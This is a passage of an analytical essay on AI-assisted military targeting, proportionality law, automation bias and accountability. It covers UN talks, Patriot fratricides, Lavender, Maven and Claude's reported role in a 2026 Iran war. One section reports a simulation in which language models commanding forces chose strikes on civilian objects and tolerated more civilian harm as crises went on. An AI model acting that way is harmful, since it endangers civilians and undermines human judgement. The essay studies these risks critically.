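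Supporters of the change had practical reasons. Israel said that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested continuous human control while a weapon operates, whereas people might exercise their judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission or activate a weapon. Singapore made a similar point against an Irish proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation. It said an air-defence system may have only seconds, too few for a person to intervene usefully. The British delegation argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. For example, a software boundary can control a munition by keeping it inside an evacuated area, without a person operating the boundary from moment to moment.

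The ICRC's position makes this dispute look less important. The ICRC told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The software boundary would count as such control if somebody chose it because of what they expected the munition to do.

In 2025, Pakistan proposed a useful distinction between judgement and control. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control meant the ability to put those decisions into effect by starting, stopping or changing an attack. On this division, most of what users must know belongs to judgement, which the final text still describes as human. For the proportionality rule, the new word order therefore matters less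 than the loss of the ban on unforeseeable effects, because a person who cannot anticipate an attack's effects has very little on which to base a judgement.

### No treaty mandate in November

The experts' report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Many states wanted the conference to order negotiations on a treaty. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, had counted 76 states willing to negotiate from the text as it stood before the September cuts. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128 members. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that even the weakened version was a sufficient foundation.

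The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and postponed deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

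Russia gave mainly legal reasons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, its delegate says that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI and that Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He adds that such weapons could reduce harm, and that human control is important but each state should choose its forms. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. In the September talks, its delegation had also insisted that the text distinguish accurately between what the law already requires and what it does not, since states belong to different treaties.

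The pro-treaty majority replied that states did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria wanted legal clarity in place of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

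Russia is partly right about proportionality, because the rule already requires attackers to estimate harm and new wording would not change that. But the September debate supports the majority's case. Israel and Austria both rely on existing IHL, yet they disagree about whether it forbids using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate. An officer deciding whether to activate such a weapon needs an answer and cannot get one from a general statement that IHL applies.

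### What national policies require

Until states agree on firmer rules, most of the detailed duties to understand these systems come from national policy. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show them the state of the system and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training and doctrine must also ensure that operators and commanders understand how a system works and what its limits are, a requirement Schmitt cited from the 2012 version.

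The directive also requires tests to show that a weapon functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. This is close to the predictability requirement that American diplomats reportedly removed from the UN text, and the Washington Post noted similar overlaps. Washington's position need not be inconsistent, because a government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes but cannot do the same with a treaty. That also makes the directive less dependable for people who live in a target area.

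In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. The administration had not published a new version by late September, so nobody outside government could yet tell whether the update kept the duties on training and understanding.

Britain's equivalent is *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive that puts into practice five ethical principles from a 2022 policy. One principle requires that AI systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to make this possible. Under the 2022 policy, how much a person must understand depends on their role. Some need only a general idea of a system's benefits and limitations, while others need to know where they should not use it and how it may fail. The policy states that complete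 transparency about every system is neither desirable nor practicable.

This sliding scale fits the division of labour in a targeting staff better than a single standard would. Its weakness is the word "appropriately", since the ministry itself decides what is appropriate for a general who approves strikes and for a captain who runs the software. If the ministry gave the general only the basic course because generals do not operate software, it could claim to have followed its own policy.

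The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a legally non-binding American initiative that more than fifty states have endorsed, is better on this point. It covers personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI, which should include the general. States should train these personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the systems, so that they can make judgements informed by the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. "Sufficiently" is as loose as "appropriately", but the declaration states what the understanding has to be sufficient for. An officer who cannot tell whether a casualty estimate holds for mud-brick houses does not understand the software well enough to judge a strike on a village of them.

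| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | Does it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN report (September 2026) | No particular person, in the Chair's summary | The weapon's use and anticipated effects, which people must be able to understand | Generally not |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators and commanders | How the autonomy works, what it can do and its limits in realistic conditions | Only as part of a weapon system |
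| UK JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and outputs, to a degree that suits the role | Yes |
| Political Declaration (2023) | People who use a system or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations, well enough to judge in context | Yes |

None of the three national and political texts sets a minimum result for training, such as passing an exam in which officers identify the conditions that make a system unreliable. An armed force can comply by running courses, but how much its officers retain from them is an empirical question.

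### The gap for decision-support systems

The last column of the table matters because decision-support systems can propose far more targets in a day than any staff could investigate. The UN report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as combining weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that ranks names for an officer to approve does not engage targets, so it falls outside this description. The 2023 US directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but it covers software that picks out or prioritises targets inside a semi-autonomous weapon.

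It is not always clear which systems count as autonomous weapons. The Chair recorded that the UN description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The Patriot system can fire by itself, so by that test it would count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator approves every shot. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description may cover even more. Earlier drafts required a system's parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final one requires only that they operate together. In a network where any sensor may feed any weapon, analytical software could count as a component because it can pass a target to an autonomous weapon. Sari adds that states might then have to review that software under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and that it is unclear whether they intended this.

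A broad reading of the UN text would close part of the gap, but in an odd way. Suppose an army sends a program's nominations to an officer on Monday and directly to armed drones on Tuesday. The program may fall under the text only because of Tuesday's use. Yet the proportionality rule applies on both days, and Monday's officer also needs to know about the program's error rate, its training data and the age of its records, which are the same on both days. JSP 936 and the Political Declaration at least treat the two uses alike, which makes them a better guide for that officer than the UN text.

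## What do operators know and check in practice?

A government can order its officers to understand a targeting system without finding out whether they do. The most detailed public evidence comes from accident investigations, because investigators examine what a crew had learned, what their screens showed and how long they had to decide. Much less is public about the AI systems that armed forces have used since 2023. Unnamed officers often describe hurried checks while their armed forces describe thorough ones, and outsiders cannot check either account against the records.

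### What the Patriot crews of 2003 did not know

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery's radar display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

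The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, meant to cover the many types available worldwide, and an aircraft making an ordinary descent towards an airfield met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

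The crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats, not false alarms, and taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But nobody had given them a reason to wait, and waiting while a real missile approached could have killed them.

The battery crew also knew too little about the airspace. The Tornado's aircrew did not know that their transponder was faulty. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They also had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. US Central Command's investigation found that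 they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Days later, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told units to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. The system stayed in automatic mode. When electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

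The director either did not know or did not remember what his order would do in that mode. He needed to know how two settings worked together, and to have practised with them often enough to remember it when a missile seemed to be approaching. A better estimate of the classification software's accuracy would not have helped him.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the human causes of both incidents. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), found that a series of operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying what it tracked. That information never reached operator training or battle procedures, and users kept believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley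 has a stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also noted that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

The task force's figures also show that a low error rate can be misleading. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties, which is a low rate even allowing for the many flights that never came near a Patriot. But enemy missiles were so rare that American Patriot units made only eleven engagements, and two of those, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The rear district in the earlier base-rate example has the same problem. According to the Defense Science Board, the largely automatic procedure would have suited heavy missile attacks,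 but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The task force recommended giving operators more control over the battery's actions, which meant changing the software, displays and training. In extracts that Hawley quotes from its classified report, the task force called for practice with confusing scenarios that include "unbriefed surprises". The Army board wanted a reassessment of how much expertise crews needed. The British board recommended, among other things, closer coordination between the people who planned the use of airspace and those who operated in it.

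The Army acted on some of this. Hawley reports that by 2017, instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications. But courses had not become much longer. The general who commissioned Hawley's study had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right.

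### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Patriot inquiries could draw on recorded data, wreckage and named witnesses, but claims about Israel's use of AI in Gaza depend mostly on anonymous testimony. +972 Magazine's April 2024 report on Lavender was based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts. The Guardian published those accounts at the same time, along with a response from the Israeli military.

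| Subject | The officers' account | The Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Marks people as suspected militants, up to 37,000 at one point | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people approved for attack |
| Errors | About 10% of the people it marked, based on a sample that staff checked by hand | Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions |
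| Time for review | Sometimes about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Directives require an independent examination |
| Civilian harm | Up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander | An individual assessment of military advantage and expected harm for each target |

The military also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one, which directly contradicts the officers. But the two accounts of how analysts review targets could both be true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Analysts can break a rule requiring independent examination, or formally comply with it in twenty seconds.

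Records of which sources analysts opened and how many names they rejected would help to show how much they checked. If the 10% figure was right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. If analysts rejected hardly anyone, they cannot have caught many of those errors. The 10% figure does at least measure the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is what an approving officer needs to know.

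The reported review time is also relevant to whether longer checks were feasible. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, which 200 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in less than three weeks. Armies at war need analysts for other work too, but these targets did not require decisions as quickly as incoming missiles do. According to +972, the army often struck people after they had gone home for the night, and someone who sleeps in the same house most nights can usually be investigated for longer than 20 seconds.

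The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had followed the law. Like the American casualty cut-off value, such a limit determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate.

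The Gospel is a separate system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has openly acknowledged using it, and said in November 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification a person made. A high rate of agreement is reassuring if analysts reached their conclusions before seeing the recommendation, but if they saw it first, they may have deferred to the machine.

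Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use reported Israeli practice to challenge the view that such systems merely assist people. They argue that the software takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their evidence about Israeli practice is only as strong as the reports it comes from. But their concern does not depend on every figure being right, because the list still determines whom analysts examine if they look only at the names on it.

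### Maven before the war with Iran

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, and it has used the results in strikes for years. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

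The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. If this account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but that did not establish whether the men inside were a threat. A commander who receives such a detection needs to know whether the software has identified a vehicle or assessed the threat from the people in it.

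Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are too old to describe the system in 2026, but an operator who knew only the 60% figure at the time would have trusted Maven far too much in fog.

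### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

By the time the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had become the Maven Smart System, a much broader product made by the company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture and recommends which unit and weapon should strike a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that it replaced eight or nine separate systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped his staff sift large amounts of data in seconds.

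Maven has included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024, but sources disagree about Claude's role. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents.

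The person who approves a strike needs to know whether the model only summarises documents or also ranks targets, because an officer who thinks it only summarises will not ask about the ranking. A summary can leave out the one document that casts doubt on a target, so its reader needs to know what the model searched and should be able to open the originals. If the model ranks targets, the reader also needs to know what it ranked them by.

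O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials have said that people stayed in the decision-making loop. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that people may be unable to keep up. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) go further in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, concluding that AI produces targets faster than people can validate them.

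A high number of strikes does not by itself prove that conclusion for Iran. Many of the targets were fixed sites, and Central Command has built up its lists over decades with scrutiny from military lawyers, as Albergotti reports. A strike that takes minutes to order can rest on months of earlier research, or on research that nobody has repeated for years.

### Did AI cause the strike on the school in Minab?

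This seems to have happened with the school in Minab, but the public evidence does not establish that AI caused the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry and submitted an initial version of its report in April, according to lawmakers cited in a CNN article that KEYT carried. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the Pentagon would not publish the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

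Unnamed officials have given different explanations for the strike. In March, they told The New York Times that it was probably caused by human error and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. By September, Bloomberg was citing officials involved in the inquiry who listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. This account of Bloomberg's reporting comes from a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

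These explanations are compatible, because some people may have left an old record uncorrected and others may then have trusted software that used it.

There is much more evidence about the old record. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off from the neighbouring military base and gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. The warning therefore never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and the main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

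Several people may have checked the target without finding the mistake. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the Pentagon that staff had repeatedly revalidated the school as a military target despite the analyst's concern. Repeated checks against the same database provide no independent confirmation, just as asking Colonel Klein's informant the same question seven times would not. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers normally re-examine targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something looked odd. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to request that comparison. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

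Consortium News' *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026) reports a more serious allegation from two of CNN's unnamed sources, who said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about the targets because they did not want to delay the target lists. If that is true, the commanders knew the most important fact about their data and chose not to act on it. No published official finding confirms the allegation.

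Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). That could explain why planners were interested in the site. But anyone who knew about the school would still have had to treat it as a civilian building and count the children in the expected harm from a strike on anything nearby. At another hearing, Cooper confirmed that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, UPI (2026) reported. Finding such places was part of the team's job, though nobody has shown that the missing staff would have found this school.

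Later that month, Cooper sent his forces a memo saying that protecting civilians was part of "every target nomination", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Such a reminder may make officers more careful, but it cannot show them a warning stored in a different database.

### When the model changes

Operators also lose knowledge when the software changes. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. An analyst who had spent a year learning what Claude tended to leave out of its summaries would have to start again with another company's model.

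*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives some idea of how much models can differ. Drinkall had three language models command forces in 90 simulated crises and counted the civilian objects they chose to attack. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's measure rising from an average of 16.5 simulated casualties in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

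These were public models without military adaptation, newer ones have replaced them, and no person reviewed their orders, so the numbers are a poor guide to Maven. But the differences between models and the change over time are both reasons to test each replacement. A staff that checked a model's advice carefully on the first day of a crisis might find it less cautious on the tenth.

### How easily do people defer to a machine?

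Field evidence rarely shows what an operator would have decided without the machine, but in an experiment researchers can record people's answers before and after they receive advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so, and could change their answers.

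People's willingness to follow the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI, but knowing more did not steadily make them more careful. Those who knew the least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser's competence also affected whether people switched.

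If the pattern holds for soldiers, a basic course could make a wary officer overconfident, which would be awkward for policies that armed forces can satisfy with such a course. But Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge that people already had and did not assign anyone to a course. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in education or habits of thought, so the study does not show what training would do.

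Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill more directly in a 2024 article in Scientific Reports. Participants briefly saw pictures, classified each as showing enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. If reviewers defer to a machine this easily, adding a reviewer does little to reduce the machine's errors.

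### Explanations, confidence scores and time

One common proposal is to show people how confident the system is. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, participants predicted people's incomes with help from an AI model. Seeing the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks to do better when they overrule it. Explanations of individual predictions did not even help participants judge when to trust the model.

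The same would probably apply to an officer who sees "55%" beside a flagged lorry. The low score is a good reason to hesitate, but the officer can improve the decision only by finding information the software did not use, for example by calling the patrol that passed the lorry an hour ago.

A 2021 study of 199 people by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Some versions made participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's decision, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. An armed force could similarly have analysts record their own identification before seeing the machine's, which would also make the Israeli military's "complete match" a meaningful measure.

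Extra time helps in the field mainly when it brings new evidence. If the Tornado crew had waited, the radar would have shown a changing flight path. At Minab, rereading the same target record for another day would have changed nothing, but checking current public imagery for a few minutes might have revealed the school.

Laboratory tasks leave out much of this. Participants usually cannot call a colleague, ask for another picture or postpone a decision, which are often an operator's best options. Nobody dies if they are wrong, and no commander is waiting for the next target. Participants also work for minutes, whereas a Patriot crew may watch a screen for weeks before anything happens. Most are members of the public. Trained officers might resist bad advice better because they know the subject, or worse because they have learned to trust the equipment. The studies' shared finding that people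 often follow bad advice is therefore more useful than any exact percentage they report.

### Experts also disagree about proportionality

Proportionality judgments are harder to study in experiments than aircraft identification because they often have no right answer. In a 2020 article in the European Journal of International Law, Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts on the law and ethics of war to judge hypothetical attacks. Respondents differed widely over how much civilian harm was acceptable, even within the same profession.

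This weakens the hope that experienced people will agree on what a reasonable commander would do. Officers might still agree about some real attacks, where they may share orders, intelligence and legal advice that a hypothetical case leaves out. The study also provides little evidence about whether they could estimate the harm correctly, because it gave them the facts of each case.

Researchers testing whether a better display improves proportionality judgements should therefore score how well officers estimate deaths separately from how well they weigh those deaths against the expected military advantage. They can compare the estimate with the actual number of deaths. To score the weighing, they can check whether officers noticed that the estimate was uncertain and responded sensibly, for example by becoming more cautious when the possible number of deaths rose from four to forty.

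### What an operator can use in one minute

A crew with a minute to decide can use a short warning that links what they see on the screen to an action they can take. With the warning "A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder can look like an anti-radiation missile when it descends, so check the return routes", the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have known when to doubt the symbol and where to look. They would have needed to practise using it in drills that included both friendly aircraft and enemy missiles, because a crew that hesitates over every symbol will eventually lose the battery to a missile.

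Operators can also learn what each mode and command will do, as long as they train on the combinations they will use in war. The order to keep launchers on standby in automatic mode was new, so the crews involved in the F/A-18 incident had little chance to learn its consequences in training. When commanders change a procedure mid-campaign, a clear message such as "ready means fire" helps operators more than another hour of training on how the radar works.

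An error rate is hard to use with a missile approaching unless someone has already converted it into the share of alerts in the area that are wrong. Few people can do that base-rate calculation in their heads under such time pressure, but staff can do it the day before and tell the crew that most alerts on a certain route will be friendly aircraft. The age of the last image is easier to use, because anyone can understand "seven years old" at a glance if the screen shows it.

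Other facts take days or weeks to find, such as whether a warning in one database reaches another, or what the training labels meant. Operators can't discover these during an attack, and it would be unfair to expect them to. But most of the strikes in this evidence did not have to happen within a minute. The Minab building had been on file for years, and the people on Lavender's list reportedly stayed on it long enough for the army to follow them home. In such cases the hurry came largely from the pace commanders had set, which they could have slowed.

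Experience does not reliably teach operators what they don't know, either. A Patriot crew soon finds out if it has shot down a friendly aircraft, but an officer who approves strikes on forty houses in a night may never hear who was inside them. After a thousand approvals, that officer may have learned that approvals go through, but not whether the targets were correct.

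## How can a claim of proportionate use be tested, and who answers if it fails?

If nobody tells officers who was inside the houses, nobody is likely to make them account for the strikes. Suppose somebody does ask about one strike in the rear district from the earlier example, where only 27% of the people the system flags are fighters.

An army major approved a strike on the home of a man whom an AI targeting system had flagged. She had read that the system flags 5% of civilians and took this to mean that 95% of the people it flags are fighters. She had not opened an intelligence summary showing that only one resident in fifty was a fighter. Her screen listed four bystanders, based on a two-month-old count. The strike killed the man, who was a mechanic with no link to the enemy, and ten of his relatives.

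The attack was unlawful because a flag that is usually wrong cannot verify a target, and the major could easily have read the summary. But she probably did not commit a war crime.

### When is not knowing a crime?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. This crime is narrower than the proportionality rule, because the excess must be clear and the attacker must know about it. It also applies only to wars between states, since the Statute's list of crimes in civil wars has no equivalent.

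The major knew that the strike would kill about four bystanders, but she thought it would also kill a fighter, so she did not know that it would bring no military advantage. Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime, even if the mistake is unreasonable. A careless mistake can therefore make an attack unlawful and also clear the person who ordered it of the crime.

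The Elements of Crimes, which guide the court's judges, may make a conviction harder still. A footnote on this offence requires the attacker to have personally made the value judgement about excessive harm. Read literally, this protects an officer who approves a list without weighing the harm, because that officer cannot have found it excessive. Judges have had few chances to address the problem. In 2024 the court issued warrants that included this charge against four senior Russian figures, but those cases concern missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, not the reliability of targeting software.

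Additional Protocol I has its own version of the offence, a "grave breach" whose suspects the treaty's member states must prosecute or hand over for trial. The harm must be excessive but need not be clearly excessive, and the attack must have caused death or serious injury. The attacker must again have acted "in the knowledge" of the result. The ICRC's 1987 commentary generally treats recklessness as enough for a grave breach, but for disproportionate attacks it interprets these words as requiring the attacker to have been certain of the result.

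In the Galić case, the judges instead required the attacker to know the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. Suppose the major had read that 2% of residents were fighters and that the system flags 5% of civilians, but had never worked out that most of the people it flagged would be civilians. Knowing those two figures might be enough under the Galić approach, but probably not under the Rome Statute.

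Recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, matters more if prosecutors charge the strike as an attack on a civilian. If the major knew that about three in four flags were wrong, she deliberately struck a man who was probably a civilian. The ICTY accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless it says otherwise, and ICC judges have generally taken this to exclude recklessness, so even knowing there was a 73% chance that he was a civilian might not be enough to convict her at the ICC.

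National law can punish plain carelessness. An American officer who neglects a duty, such as a major who skips a check that her orders require, can be guilty of dereliction. But armed forces rarely prosecute anyone for a mistaken strike. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. Military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but not intentionally. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

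Officers who suspect that a system is unreliable but avoid asking are harder to classify. Many national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Rome Statute does not mention it. If the major had told an analyst not to put the 27% figure in writing, a prosecutor could at least use that instruction as evidence that the major already knew the figure.

### Should her commander have known?

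Suppose the colonel above the major had brought the software into the rear district without asking whether anyone had tested it in such a place. Military commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. "Should have known" covers careless ignorance, so this rule seems like the natural way to punish a commander who failed to learn a system's limits.

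In *Command Responsibility* (2021), the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller writes that commanders using autonomous weapons have a duty to seek out reasonably available information and cannot rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. In his view, a higher commander who misstated a weapon's reliability may face discipline for poor training, but the lower commander may still be liable if she should have known the weapon's limits.

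This is persuasive as a statement of commanders' duties, but it has a serious gap as criminal law. The colonel answers for crimes by his subordinates, but the major probably committed none, and software cannot commit one. Even if the colonel should have known about the machine's error rate, that error rate is not a crime. He would be in danger of conviction only if the major had knowingly struck civilians and the colonel had ignored the signs.

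Political leaders have more protection than the colonel, because a civilian can be held responsible as a superior only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister could let the court examine war crimes involving AI. The warrants allege that the two men are responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks directed at civilians. The court would first have to decide whether particular attacks violated the principle of distinction.

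*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that judges should adapt command responsibility and accomplice liability to decision-support systems such as Lavender and the Gospel. It rightly rejects strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault, so an officer who had made every feasible check could still go to prison. But ICC judges have limited freedom to adapt the law, because under the Rome Statute they must interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. States could more safely create a new offence, such as recklessly using a targeting system outside its tested conditions.

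Even a new offence would leave some failures without a guilty person. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors with autonomous weapons are likely to come from a series of linked mistakes, and it favours accountability for the whole system of people and machines. In the mechanic's case, a tester recorded the error rate without a warning about base rates, an analyst filed a summary that the major never opened, and nobody updated the count of residents, but these mistakes may not justify sending anyone to prison.

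### What does the state owe?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I it must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. No individual has to be found guilty first, so the mechanic's surviving family could have a good claim against the state even if the ICC would acquit the major.

The state is not responsible for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But the army held both facts that would have exposed the danger, because one office had the error rate and another had the share of fighters. Lawyers have not settled how far a court may combine what different officials knew. There is a good argument for doing so here, because exchanging the two facts was a feasible precaution. If courts could not combine this knowledge, a state could reduce its responsibility by preventing its testers and analysts from sharing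 information.

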